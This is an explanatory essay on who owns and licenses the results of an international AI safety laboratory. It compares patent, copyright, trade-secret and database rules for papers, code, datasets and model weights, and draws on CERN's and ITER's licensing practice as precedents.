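# Intellectual property in international AI safety research bodies

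## Why an international AI research body needs rules on ownership

Intellectual property is the set of legal rights that give people and organisations control over inventions, texts, software and confidential information. An intergovernmental research body is one that states set up by agreement, fund and govern together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, is the best-known example, and several researchers have proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to work on technical ways to reduce the risks of AI. Such a body would produce results that somebody could own, and its member states would have to agree on who owns them.

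Suppose twelve governments fund a laboratory of this kind, and its staff find a way to train language models so that they invent facts half as often. This is a safety result, meaning a finding, tool or dataset whose main use is to make AI systems more reliable, easier to inspect or harder to misuse. It is also worth a lot of money, because hospitals and banks that did not trust chatbots before would now pay for them. One of the twelve states has two large AI companies, and the other eleven have none. A thirteenth state, which paid nothing, also has a large AI company.

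If the laboratory publishes the method, every developer can adopt it, including the one in the thirteenth state. This is mostly good for safety work. Ho and colleagues point out that accidents and misuse have effects across borders, and see value in international safety research if it speeds up progress or widens the reach of the results. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" make a related argument, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. They say profit-seeking companies may undersupply public goods such as robustness benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful bias, so governments should pay for them.

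But a finance ministry that paid a twelfth of the cost will want to know what it received that the thirteenth state did not. The laboratory could patent the method and charge outsiders, but then some developers would go without the safer technique. It could keep the method secret and share it only with companies in member states, but then nearly all the commercial gain would go to the one member that has such companies. A rule to publish safety results and sell the rest would not settle the matter, because this method is both a safety result and something the laboratory could sell.

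### Patents, copyright, trade secrets and licences

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to twenty years from filing and only in the countries where the patent is in force. In exchange, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. In Europe, an invention that is already public is no longer new, so a paper published even a day before filing will generally defeat the application. US law gives inventors up to a year after their own disclosure to file. A laboratory that wants to keep the option of patenting everywhere therefore has to file before it publishes.

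Not every training method can be patented. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide to EU law, explains that the European Patent Office (EPO) treats machine-learning algorithms as mathematical methods. They become patentable when they contribute to a technical solution to a technical problem, for example in medical devices or image and speech processing. Under that test, a claim to a model that reads medical scans more accurately would probably have a better chance of succeeding than a claim to a model that is more truthful in general. US patent law excludes abstract ideas, so the wording of the claim matters there too.

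Copyright arises automatically when somebody creates an original work, and it covers the expression, not the idea. In *SAS Institute*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that copyright in a computer program does not extend to the program's functionality, its programming language or its data formats. Copyright in the laboratory's paper would stop a rival from reprinting the text but not from training a model by the method it describes.

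A trade secret is protected only as long as it stays secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, the information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Anyone who discovers the same thing independently, or works it out by lawful reverse engineering, may use it. Publication generally ends the protection permanently.

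A licence is the owner's permission to use something. An exclusive licence goes to only one user, while a non-exclusive licence lets the owner give the same permission to others. A royalty-free licence has no fee, and a field-of-use licence is limited to one purpose or industry. For example, the laboratory could let anyone use its training method for free in safety testing but charge for its use in commercial products.

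Such a limit is stronger if a patent or copyright covers what is licensed, because the owner can then sue anyone who uses the invention or work without permission, including people who never signed the licence. Without that protection, the licence is only a contract, which binds only the parties to it.

### Which right covers which output

An AI laboratory produces several kinds of work, and intellectual property rights fit some of them poorly. For EU law, the table is based on Chambers.

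| Output | Rights that may cover it | What outsiders may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Copyright in the text and figures; a patent on the method, if the laboratory applied in time | Use the method, unless there is a patent |
| Code | Copyright, where the code is original | Write another program that does the same job |
| Evaluation set (the questions or tasks that test a model) | Copyright or database right; trade secret while unpublished | Build another test of the same ability |
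| Training data | Copyright in an original selection or arrangement; database right; trade secret while unpublished | Gather similar data from the original sources |
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves) | Copyright doubtful; trade secret and contract | After a public release, possibly anything |
| Know-how (what staff have learned about making training work) | Trade secret and contract | Discover it independently |

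The database right in the table is specific to Europe. It protects substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, but not in creating it. A laboratory that spends a year collecting and verifying reports of AI failures could qualify, while one that has a model generate a million artificial examples may not. Henderson and Lemley (2024) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the United States has no free-standing database right. Copyright in a collection there depends on creative selection or arrangement, so the same dataset could have an owner in France but none in the United States.

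Evaluation sets raise a further difficulty because there are scientific as well as commercial reasons to keep them secret. A model that has trained on the test questions will get a misleadingly high score, so a laboratory may want to withhold part of a test even if it does not want to sell it.

Training data usually contains other people's work, and the laboratory's legal status can affect its right to copy that work. EU law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive allows research organisations to copy lawfully accessible works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 also covers commercial developers, but rightsholders can opt out. A laboratory that trained models for sale might lose the Article 3 exception and have to respect those opt-outs.

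The Court of Justice has yet to rule on whether Article 4 covers the training of language models, a question raised in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. An Advocate General gave the court a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he considers that the exception generally allows such training, subject to opt-outs and to the facts of each case. He also advised the judges not to answer the training questions because they are hypothetical in that dispute. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warns that some of his views on the hypothetical matters are provisional, so they are not yet a sound basis for a laboratory's data policy.

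### Whether copyright covers model weights

A model's weights are often the most valuable thing an AI laboratory makes, because anyone who has them can run the model. They also have the weakest legal position of any of the laboratory's outputs.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that US copyright probably does not cover model weights, for two reasons. First, the US Copyright Office requires a human author who exercises creative control over a work and actually forms its expressive elements. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but the training process sets the billions of individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley compare the developer to a client who instructs a commissioned artist, the Copyright Office's own analogy for people who write prompts. Second, US law excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation from copyright, and weights are in effect the procedure by which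 a model turns inputs into outputs.

One objection is that US courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, although hardly anybody can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas no human wrote the weights in any form. That seems right, but it doesn't account for the developer's choices. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make the trainers authors.

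The requirement of a human author has become firmer since then. *No Copyright for AI Artwork Without Human Involvement* (Hoover, 2026) reports that government lawyers told the US Supreme Court in January 2026 that artwork made entirely by AI does not qualify for copyright. Stephen Thaler, an inventor who has spent years seeking legal recognition for what his AI systems produce, brought the case. The court refused to hear it on 2 March 2026, according to Ham's blog post *AI Generated Works Copyright*, and the ruling against Thaler remained in place. The case was about a picture, so it applies to model weights only by analogy.

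The European position is similar but less settled. Chambers calls copyright in weights "doubtful" because weights normally result from optimisation rather than free and creative human choices, and says the Court of Justice had not recognised such a right as of September 2026. The main alternative is the database right. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a January 2024 legal blog post, calls it a strong candidate. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), from a French law firm, rejects it and recommends trade secrecy as the main protection. Even if the database right did cover weights, it would protect only makers based in the EU, so a laboratory with its seat in Geneva or Singapore might get nothing from it.

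Other people may have rights in the weights. In a non-binding report of 9 May 2025 (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use*, 2025), the US Copyright Office said this depends on whether the model has retained or memorised substantial protected expression (Cline Williams, *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

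European courts have disagreed on whether an AI model can itself be a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in the parameters of OpenAI's models were reproductions of those lyrics. A week earlier the English High Court had ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it. Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK* attributes part of the difference to evidence. The Munich court inferred memorisation from outputs that contained the lyrics, while the English court had no evidence that the model had memorised a work. An international laboratory could therefore infringe a songwriter's copyright by distributing its model's weights, even if it had no copyright of its own in them.

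This makes publicly released weights hard to control. If the laboratory posts a model under a licence that permits only safety research, the person who downloads it from the laboratory may be bound by the licence, but someone who gets a copy from that person has not agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley add that some US courts may refuse to enforce the licence even against the first person, where it forbids copying that copyright law allows. They cite Meta, which sent takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting its Llama model and gave up once copies had spread and recipients had begun to contest the notices. As of late 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. A safety body must therefore choose between keeping weights secret and controlling their use by contract, and releasing them and relying mostly on goodwill and whatever laws states pass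 against harmful uses.

### Inventions made largely by an AI system

The training method in the opening example might come from an AI system. The United States and Europe both require a patent to have a human inventor, but they differ on how much that person must have done.

The US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its guidance on inventorship for AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. The *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and examiners must reject any application that lists one as an inventor. It applies the ordinary test of conception, which requires the inventor to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

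If a researcher asks an AI system for a way to halve the number of facts a model makes up and receives a finished method, then on a strict reading of this rule nobody can patent it, because she supplied only the goal and no person conceived the invention. Her claim would be much stronger if she had specified the main steps herself and used the system to test and tune them. The Office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so a weak claim may go unnoticed until somebody challenges the patent.

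Europe's standard looks easier to meet. Thaler had also applied for a European patent on a food container that he said his machine DABUS had conceived. In *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (5 February 2026), an EPO Board of Appeal confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor. It reasoned that developing an invention with AI always requires some human input or influence, so a person who made a "causal contribution" can be the inventor.

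The Board cited two similar national rulings. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024 that a human contribution of any type or intensity is enough for inventorship if it significantly influenced the overall success. In 2025 a Swiss court accepted Thaler himself as inventor because he had helped supply data and train the machine, accepted its solutions and recognised that they amounted to an invention.

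Thaler nevertheless lost his appeal in the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0528/25 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2026). His main request named him on the official form, but an attached statement declared that DABUS had conceived the invention, and the Board did not accept this as a clear designation. That request failed because of the contradiction, not because he had used AI.

The researcher with the finished method might therefore obtain a patent in Munich but not in Washington. A laboratory that files in many countries should record who proposed what, and when, as the work proceeds. It should also name a human inventor in its first application, because the USPTO will not let a US application claim the filing date of an earlier foreign one that lists only an AI tool as inventor. Copyright raises a similar question for code and text. The more of them an AI system writes without human creative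 choices, the less of the laboratory's output anyone can license.

### Background and generated intellectual property

Under the European Patent Convention, the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or to whoever takes over the inventor's rights. An international laboratory will have its own employees, researchers on loan from universities and engineers on loan from companies, and each may owe inventions to a different employer. The founding agreement and the employment contracts have to settle who owns inventions before anyone makes one. The usual starting point is to distinguish what people bring to a project from what they make in it.

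Background intellectual property means the rights and know-how that a participant held before the project, or made outside it, and brings in. Generated intellectual property, which some organisations call "foreground" or "results", means the rights and know-how created in the project's own work. If a company lends the laboratory a language model and the laboratory's staff then write a tool that detects when the model is about to produce a made-up fact, the model is background and the tool is generated.

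Participants normally keep ownership of their background, the intellectual property they bring to the project, and grant the others limited permission to use it. For AI safety, this is likely to be the harder half of the agreement. Chatham House expects that a CERN-like body would probably not control the most capable systems itself and would depend on companies for information about them. That information would include proprietary data, model designs and engineering insights that the companies prefer to keep to themselves. Chatham House also reports a concern that good evaluations may require copying a company's model, which could damage the company's commercial interests. Companies are unlikely to hand over weights unless the agreement states who may see them, for what purpose, and what happens to the copies at the end.

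The boundary between background and results is not always clear. If the laboratory retrains the borrowed model by its new method, the resulting weights contain both the company's work and the laboratory's. The company will call them an improved version of its own product, while the laboratory will call them a result. Copyright may not cover the weights, so a court could have little besides the contract on which to base a decision. A result may also be useless without the background it depends on. If a detection tool works only inside one company's model, members who receive the tool also need the right to use the model.

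### Three forms of collective ownership

Once it is clear what counts as generated, the members can arrange to hold it together in three main ways.

The organisation itself can own the results and license them to members and outsiders. Users then deal with one office, one owner can enforce the rights, and changing the terms takes one decision. In the opening example, the laboratory would own the patent on the training method, give all twelve members a royalty-free licence and charge the company in the thirteenth state. Control is the weak point, because members with different interests will press the same governing council. The state with two AI companies has the most to gain from cheap commercial terms, while the eleven others have more to gain from fees.

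Alternatively, the members can co-own the results, each with a share. This looks fair to governments that have all paid, but national laws differ on what a co-owner may do if no contract settles the matter. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent can use the invention and license it to others without asking the rest or sharing the income. In the United Kingdom, a co-owner can use the invention but needs the others' consent to license it. By default, any one of the twelve members could license the US patent to the company in the thirteenth state or block a licence under the British patent. Co-owners can replace both rules by contract, and an international body that chose co-ownership would need to do so.

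Under the remaining arrangement, the participant whose staff invented a result owns it and must license it to the others. This suits work spread across universities and companies, because the owner keeps a reason to develop the result and is usually best able to do so. Much depends on what "must license" means. The licence can be free for any purpose, free for research with a fee for products, or merely offered on reasonable terms. A member with no AI industry may be unable to use its licence. The agreement also has to keep the duty to license in force if the owner sells the patent or leaves the project.

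These arrangements were made for patents and copyrights, where ownership does not depend on who holds a copy, but with weights and know-how it nearly does. If twelve states co-owned a set of secret weights and each kept a copy, the weights would be only as secure as the least careful state kept them, and one leak could end the protection for all twelve. The organisation could avoid most of that risk by owning the weights itself and letting members run the model on its computers without ever receiving the file. A member that left would then have no copy to take, which some governments would see as a reason to stay and others as a reason not to join.

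## How CERN publishes its science and licenses its technology

People who propose a jointly funded AI laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI". CERN's future member states agreed on its founding treaty, the CERN Convention, in 1953. Article II limits CERN to fundamental nuclear research and closely related work, and rules out work for military requirements. It also requires the results of CERN's experimental and theoretical work to be "published or otherwise made generally available".

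The ban and the duty to publish both date from a time when the public was acutely aware of what nuclear technology had done in the war, according to CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019). In its early years, CERN met the duty mainly by publishing in scientific journals. Open-source software, open hardware designs and open data came later, and CERN has had a formal Open Science Policy since 1 October 2022, according to *CERN OS Policy* (Dallmeier-Tiessen, 2023).

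Article II does not mention ownership or require CERN to give anything away. CERN (2019) argues in its patent policy that patenting is entirely in line with its mission because a patent is a form of publication. This is true of the knowledge, since anyone can read a patent, but less true of the invention, which only licensees may use while the patent is in force. On CERN's reading, the world is entitled to learn its findings, but CERN can still decide who uses its technology and on what terms.

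### One invention, from disclosure to licence

A CERN engineer might invent an optical-fibre sensor that measures the temperature inside a superconducting magnet and that makers of hospital scanners could also use. Any deal with those makers would come under CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020), because they work outside particle physics.

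The engineer should first disclose the sensor to CERN's knowledge transfer experts, the staff who handle patents and licences. (The policy uses "should" here, not "must".) They check that CERN owns the invention, assess who might use it and choose a form of protection. She should not make the invention public until they have decided. They have four weeks to tell her whether CERN will seek a patent.

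The engineer has to wait because an invention must still be new when CERN files for a patent. CERN warns its staff that even a meeting inside the laboratory can count as publication if an outsider attends without having signed a confidentiality agreement. The rule is "patent first, publish after", and she can publish as soon as the application is in. If her paper is due sooner, CERN can file before it has finished assessing the market, so patenting should delay the paper by weeks rather than years.

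CERN normally owns what it develops in its scientific programme. If another institute helped invent a technology, the two may own it jointly, but they then need a written agreement on protection, use and revenue. CERN also insists on free use of the technology for its own research, whoever owns it.

Patents are expensive, and CERN files them sparingly. In its own example, protecting one invention in ten countries for twenty years costs about CHF 250,000. It takes no defensive patents, and it stays out of fields where patents are controversial enough to damage its reputation. After the first filing, the sensor patent would have to pass a series of commercial tests:

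| Age of the patent application or patent | What CERN needs in order to continue |
|---|---|
| 12 months | A company that is interested in the invention or a new company founded on it, and a reasonable case that the invention is patentable |
| 30 months | At least one licence that pays royalties, signed or close to it |
| Under 7 years, at each review | Some licence income that year; if it is less than the upkeep, it must have grown since the year before |
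| 7 years or more, at each review | Licence income above the cost of upkeep, or a likely prospect of it |

CERN should abandon a patent that fails the last two tests. Anyone may then use the invention, provided the patent office has already published the application. This is a sensible result of a commercial failure, because CERN has a duty to make its work available.

A scanner company that wants to use a CERN sensor signs a licence. CERN generally puts the terms in writing even when it charges nothing. For a commercial licence, it asks for a fair share of the revenue. Universities normally get better terms for non-commercial use, though they have to cover at least the cost of producing the licence. CERN supplies the technology "as is", without guarantees, and doesn't normally commit to deadlines or specifications, because its scientific programme comes first.

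The rules change somewhat if a company helps to develop the sensor further. At the outset, each partner must identify the background intellectual property that the project needs. The partner that generates a result should own it. CERN gets free access to the results for its scientific programme, and to any of the company's background intellectual property it needs to use them there. It can also pass that background property to a manufacturer to have the equipment made. This right matters because CERN does not want to manufacture equipment itself, and a free licence would be of little use if nobody could build the device.

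### Dissemination before revenue

The first of the ten general principles in CERN's policy gives dissemination priority over revenue when the two conflict. If one scanner company offered CHF 1 million for exclusive use of a CERN sensor, and five others offered CHF 100,000 each to share it, CERN should license it to the five.

CERN may license a technology exclusively if no company is willing to share it. A firm may need years of investment to turn a laboratory sensor into a medical product, and it may refuse to start if a rival can copy the result. CERN considers an exclusive licence when the investment is large and the licensee or its investors need that protection, or when an industrial partner has paid in full for the research. The licensee keeps its exclusivity only if it exploits the technology, so it can't buy the licence and shelve the invention.

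CERN sets tighter limits on exclusive licences for spin-offs, which are new companies formed to exploit its technology. These licences cover only specific fields of application, last for a fixed period and depend on the company meeting agreed milestones (CERN, 2018). A spin-off might have exclusive rights to use a CERN sensor in hospital scanners for five years, while CERN could still license the sensor to a maker of rocket fuel tanks. CERN takes no shares in spin-offs. If their licence is non-exclusive, it may drop or delay the upfront fee and waive royalties for a period such as the first year.

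New (2012), in *European Nuclear Lab CERN Launches New "Easy IP" Plan*, reported that CERN would also offer patented technologies royalty-free, under exclusive or non-exclusive licences. The head of its Knowledge Transfer Group explained that some inventions were too early-stage for a company to risk money on. The 2019 patent rules require a patent to bring in revenue, so CERN would find it hard to keep one that it licensed only royalty-free.

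Two of the ten principles deal with industry in the member states. CERN must give companies in all member states equal opportunities, for example by advertising its technologies widely, and it prefers to transfer technology to companies established there. It also avoids competing with them, and takes on contract research only if no company in a member state has the technology to do the work. But the policy gives these companies no discount or head start in licensing, and it does not exclude others. In the earlier example, the company in the thirteenth state could apply for a licence to the sensor and might well get one.

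### How CERN divides the income

CERN normally splits the net revenue from a technology equally between the section or team that developed it, that team's department, and the knowledge transfer fund, which pays for further projects to get CERN technology into use. The team's share is capped at CHF 100,000 a year for each case and the department's at CHF 200,000 a year, with the fund receiving the rest.

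Suppose the sensor earns CHF 900,000 net in one year. Each third would be CHF 300,000, but both ceilings apply:

- The team receives CHF 100,000.
- The department receives CHF 200,000.
- The fund receives its own CHF 300,000, plus the CHF 200,000 and CHF 100,000 above the two ceilings, which makes CHF 600,000.

If a technology earned CHF 240,000, the team, the department and the fund would each get CHF 80,000, since neither the team nor the department would have reached its ceiling. The team's share stops growing once the technology earns CHF 300,000, and the department's once it earns CHF 600,000. All income above CHF 600,000 goes to the fund. The team and the department receive their shares in their operating budgets for the following year. The scheme pays nothing to the inventor personally or to the member states.

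The sums are tiny beside CERN's budget of more than CHF 1 billion a year. Even CHF 900,000 from a single technology would be less than 0.1% of it. CERN's *ARIES AMICI workshop presentation* reports 41 knowledge transfer contracts with industry and other external partners in 2017, and such contracts can cover consultancy and services as well as licences. Financially, CERN aims only for its patents to pay for themselves collectively. The policy also requires an annual report to the Finance Committee on the number and types of contracts and partners, but not on licensing income.

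### Open-source software and the military ban

CERN favours open-source licences for its software, which let anyone use, change and pass on the code, partly because it often has little choice. CERN's *Policy on Software Dissemination* (2017) notes that most software written at the laboratory contains outside components, usually open-source, whose licences can restrict what CERN does with the whole program. Many projects also have contributors from several institutes, who may disagree about the terms.

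CERN can freely choose the licence for software it wrote entirely itself. It recommends an open licence for software that others can build many different applications on, or for projects that depend on outside contributors. In other situations it recommends a proprietary licence, such as when a commercial partner wants the software for a specialised use, or when versions made by non-experts could harm CERN. CERN's Open Source Program Office now handles these cases. It establishes who contributed to a program and who owns it, assesses the legal, reputational and safety risks, and recommends a licence (Tenaglia, 2025, *OpenSource CERN*).

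Once CERN has released a version of a program under an open-source licence, it cannot revoke that licence. It can still offer the same program under a second, paid licence to companies that don't want to share their own changes. However, CERN says there are very few successful examples of selling software after an open release.

Open-source licensing also conflicts with CERN's 2020 policy, which forbids knowledge transfer for military applications. CERN can write that ban into a licence for the sensor, but an open-source licence does not let the owner restrict how people use the software, and CERN admits that it cannot enforce the ban there. CERN has in effect put wide dissemination of software ahead of control over its use. A laboratory working on dangerous AI capabilities might not want to make the same choice.

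### The release of the World Wide Web

The Web began as a way for physicists at different institutes to share information. In 1992, when perhaps fewer than 50 web servers existed, its inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, and his first collaborator, Robert Cailliau, were discussing how to spread it. According to Cailliau in *Twenty years of a free and open www*, universities at the time tended to patent their inventions to make money. The two men considered charging a royalty for every installation, or buying the rights from CERN and starting a company.

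They got as far as a price list. Berners-Lee and Cailliau (1993), in *World-Wide Web distribution conditions*, asked CERN's administration to authorise a set of terms, attached as a draft dated 22 January 1993. CERN's Web software would be free for particle physicists everywhere and for academic institutes in member states. Most others would pay:

- People who only read the Web would pay a nominal fee, such as 50 ECU for a browser on one workstation. (The ECU was the accounting unit that preceded the euro.)
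- A company that used the Web only internally would pay 500 ECU for a single licence, or 25,000 ECU for a site with up to 500 users.
- A company that built the software into its own products would pay a fifth of CERN's development cost, for which the draft gives a current figure of 100,000 ECU. It could instead share source code or lend CERN a programmer for six months.
- Academic and educational government bodies in non-member states would be on the same terms as those companies.

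Under the draft, anyone who published information freely on the internet would pay nothing, and military users were excluded altogether. This was tiered licensing, in which the price depends on who the user is and what they want to do. It would have given member states a clear benefit, since their universities would have had free software that a comparable body in a non-member state had to pay for or do work in return for.

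Even this draft listed a basic browser, a basic server and the library of code that other programs relied on as free under the GNU licences. These are copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. CERN put the same three items into the public domain on 30 April 1993, in a document signed by Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber (Dinmore, 2023, *30 years of a free and open Web*). It gave up all its intellectual property in them and let anyone use, copy, modify and redistribute them. The release therefore changed less for these three programs than the price list suggests. It mainly removed the copyleft conditions, and it also left CERN with no way to exclude military users.

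Cailliau gives several reasons for making the Web freely available. The University of Minnesota had started to charge royalties for Gopher, a rival system, and use of Gopher had stagnated. He and Berners-Lee also had no polished product to sell, only some standards and a few programs that used them, and they had to compete with several established networks. They decided to follow what Cailliau calls the traditional CERN model, in the spirit of the Convention. It then took him about six months with CERN's Legal Service to get a document signed. The lawyers had never handled such a case, and the laboratory belonged to 20 states.

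The declaration stated that it set no precedent for other CERN software, and Berners-Lee (1993) repeated this when he announced the declaration a week later in *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain*. The directors who signed the declaration therefore did not think the Convention obliged CERN to give up its rights in everything it wrote.

By late 1993 there were over 500 known web servers, and CERN says the release had an immediate effect on the Web's spread. It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the legal terms, because Mosaic, an easy-to-use browser from the University of Illinois, appeared the same year and would have attracted users anyway. But the comparison with Gopher makes it plausible that fees would have slowed the Web's growth.

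Once CERN had put its web software in the public domain, it could not stop a company from making a proprietary version or require anyone to credit the laboratory. According to CERN's *Licensing the Web*, François Flückiger, who took over the technical team in 1994, chose a different approach for version 3 of the server software. CERN kept the copyright and gave everyone permanent permission to use and change the code without charge, provided they acknowledged its origin. Others could still distribute modified versions under more restrictive terms, so CERN later came to prefer copyleft licences. It also stopped writing its own software licences and adopted standard ones, because users recognised them at once.

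### The Open Hardware Licence

CERN needed a separate licence for hardware. Its engineers had developed White Rabbit, a timing system that synchronises about 1,000 devices to within a billionth of a second over up to ten kilometres of optical fibre. They wanted outsiders to improve designs like this one, much as programmers improve open-source software. Javier Serrano, the engineer behind the project, attributed this to "well-intentioned envy" of colleagues who wrote code for Linux (CERN, 2011).

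Ayass and Serrano's *The CERN Open Hardware Licence* explains why an open-source software licence would not have worked well. Such licences rely on copyright, and copyright in a circuit drawing may not extend to the circuit. Under British law, for example, a person can generally build an object from a design document without infringing the document's copyright. CERN therefore used the licence to the drawings as the basis of a contract with anyone who modified or manufactured the design. The licence also covers any of the designer's patents that a user needs.

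The lawyers and engineers debated whether to make the licence copyleft. They thought it fair for CERN to benefit from other people's improvements, since those people had benefited from its designs. However, hardware costs money to manufacture, and companies might refuse to invest in a product whose design they had to share. CERN asked a few potential manufacturers, who said they were willing, and it went ahead with copyleft. By March 2012, 19 projects on its Open Hardware Repository used the licence, and companies had begun to list the products in their catalogues. This sample was small and probably consisted mostly of specialised laboratory equipment, so it is weak evidence of whether a mass-market manufacturer would accept the same terms.

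CERN also wanted to know how many products people made from its designs, so that it could show its effect on society. It could not make reporting compulsory without breaking the conventions of open licensing, and it did not want to scare companies off, so the licence only invites manufacturers to report the type, quantity and dates of what they produce. An intergovernmental body that gives its technology away will often have this problem, because the people who benefit have no reason to tell it, and its members may want evidence of the benefits.

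The Open Source Initiative's *CERN Open Hardware Licence Version 2* (2020) describes three variants of the licence. The permissive variant lets people keep their improvements private, the weakly reciprocal variant requires some sharing, and the strongly reciprocal variant requires more. None of the three reserves anything for member states. Members benefit from a copyleft design through better equipment for their laboratory, not through money.

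### What openness costs CERN's members

CERN's members can accept the duty to publish because particle physics findings have little direct market value. No company can sell the mass of the Higgs boson, and a state that reads about it gains no commercial advantage over the states that funded the research. The inventions that do have a market, such as the sensor, are by-products of building accelerators and detectors. CERN can patent those before it publishes, so it rarely has to choose between publishing its main scientific results and earning income.

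The Web is the obvious counterexample. It was also a by-product, but it became far more valuable than anything else CERN has made, and the member states still funded the laboratory even though they received no more from the Web than anyone else. In 1993 nobody knew what the Web would become, so no government had to approve giving away a technology worth billions, and the case doesn't show that states would do so willingly. The members may also have given up much less than it seems, because users could have gone elsewhere if CERN had charged them.

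CERN Courier suggests that CERN, knowing what it knows now, would still release the Web, though under a modern open-source licence. That may be right about the laboratory's culture, but its member states' finance ministries might disagree.

An AI laboratory that copied Article II word for word would probably face this choice more often, because some of its main results, like the training method in the opening example, would themselves be worth money. It could file for a patent and then publish, as CERN does. But if patent law does not cover the method, publishing it would leave the laboratory with very little to license.

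## How ITER licenses research use and commercial use differently

ITER is a closer precedent for an AI laboratory than CERN is, because its members are jointly developing a technology that each hopes to sell one day, while CERN's members mostly share findings that nobody can sell. ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, intended to show whether nuclear fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, could become a practical source of power. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which represents the EU countries.

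Several of these members are commercial and military rivals, and if fusion works, their companies will compete to build the power plants. The members' basic bargain is to share the scientific and technological benefits equally for fusion research and other benefits "on an equitable basis", according to the preamble to the treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (U.S. Department of Energy copy).

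Under Article 10 of the 2006 ITER Agreement, the members and the ITER Organization, the international body that runs the project, support the "widest appropriate dissemination" of what they create. They apply the rules equally to every member and write matching terms into their contracts with suppliers. An Annex on Information and Intellectual Property sets out who gets which licence.

The comparison with AI is limited because in 2006 nobody had a fusion power plant to sell, and most people expected to wait decades for one. A government gives up little by promising its rivals a licence to a product that does not exist, but a state whose companies already earn billions from AI would give up much more.

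### Who owns an invention

Members contribute to ITER mostly by supplying equipment. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), the European Commission expected contributions in kind to make up more than 80% of construction resources, with the components divided into about 90 packages. Each member has a Domestic Agency, which orders the member's share of the components from companies and delivers them to France. An invention is therefore at least as likely to come from one of these companies as from the staff at the reactor site.

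Under the Annex, a member, its Domestic Agency or a contractor that creates something in the course of ITER work may claim the rights to it in every country. National law determines whether the government or the company holds those rights.

The ITER Organization owns what its staff invent, including staff on loan from the members. If a Chinese engineer on secondment invents a better magnet joint, the patent belongs to the ITER Organization, and her home institute can use it only under the licence that China receives. The same applies to visiting researchers who work on the general programme, unless the Council, the members' governing body, agrees otherwise. Other visitors need an individual arrangement. The Council decides how to reward staff inventors, and the ITER Organization keeps any royalties it earns.

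Two members own an invention jointly if they made it together and cannot separate their contributions for the purpose of protecting it. They must then agree on how to use it. The Annex sets no default terms, so if they fail to agree, they may have to rely on national rules for co-owners, which conflict. A member that decides not to seek protection in a country must tell the ITER Organization, which can apply there instead.

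As at CERN, patenting comes before publication. The ITER Organization must publish its scientific results, or otherwise make them widely available, after a reasonable period in which it can obtain protection. The Agreement doesn't specify the length of that period. For the members' inventions, the Agreement makes only a general promise of "appropriate" dissemination. Each member may translate, copy and distribute information that arises directly from ITER work, as long as the use is non-commercial.

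### Licences by purpose

The owner of an ITER invention has different duties depending on what the other members want to do with it. These are the terms for intellectual property generated in the project, when a member or its contractor owns it:

| Use | What the owner must offer | Price | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly sponsored fusion research | A non-exclusive licence that the owner cannot revoke | Free | The ITER Organization and its sub-licensees; other members and their sub-licensees in their own territory |
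| Commercial fusion | A non-exclusive licence on equal and non-discriminatory terms, which the owner can revoke only for breach of contract | Open to negotiation, but no worse than the terms other licensees get | Other members and their own companies, in their own territory |
| Anything outside fusion | Nothing, though the Annex encourages voluntary deals | Whatever the parties agree | Whoever makes a deal with the owner |

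The free research licence is strong because the owner can't withdraw it or favour some members over others. The commercial licence is weaker because its price is limited only if the owner has already licensed the invention to someone else. For example, if a Japanese owner licenses an ITER invention to a Japanese manufacturer for 2% of sales, it must offer India terms at least as good. If the owner hasn't licensed the invention to anyone, it must still make a licence available to India, but the Annex sets no maximum price and no method for calculating one, so the owner could start by asking for 20%.

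India would also have trouble getting a ruling. The Agreement provides for consultation and mediation, but a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. In practice, the commercial right probably depends on the members wanting to stay on good terms while they still need each other's components.

It is also unclear whether some privately funded research counts as research or commercial use. The free licence covers *publicly sponsored* research, so a start-up that pays for experiments with investors' money does not clearly qualify, even if it has nothing to sell yet. The Annex does not define commercial fusion use. The free licence on the ITER Organization's own inventions, however, covers "fusion research and development", with no mention of public sponsorship. The same start-up might therefore get a free licence from the ITER Organization but have to pay a member's contractor.

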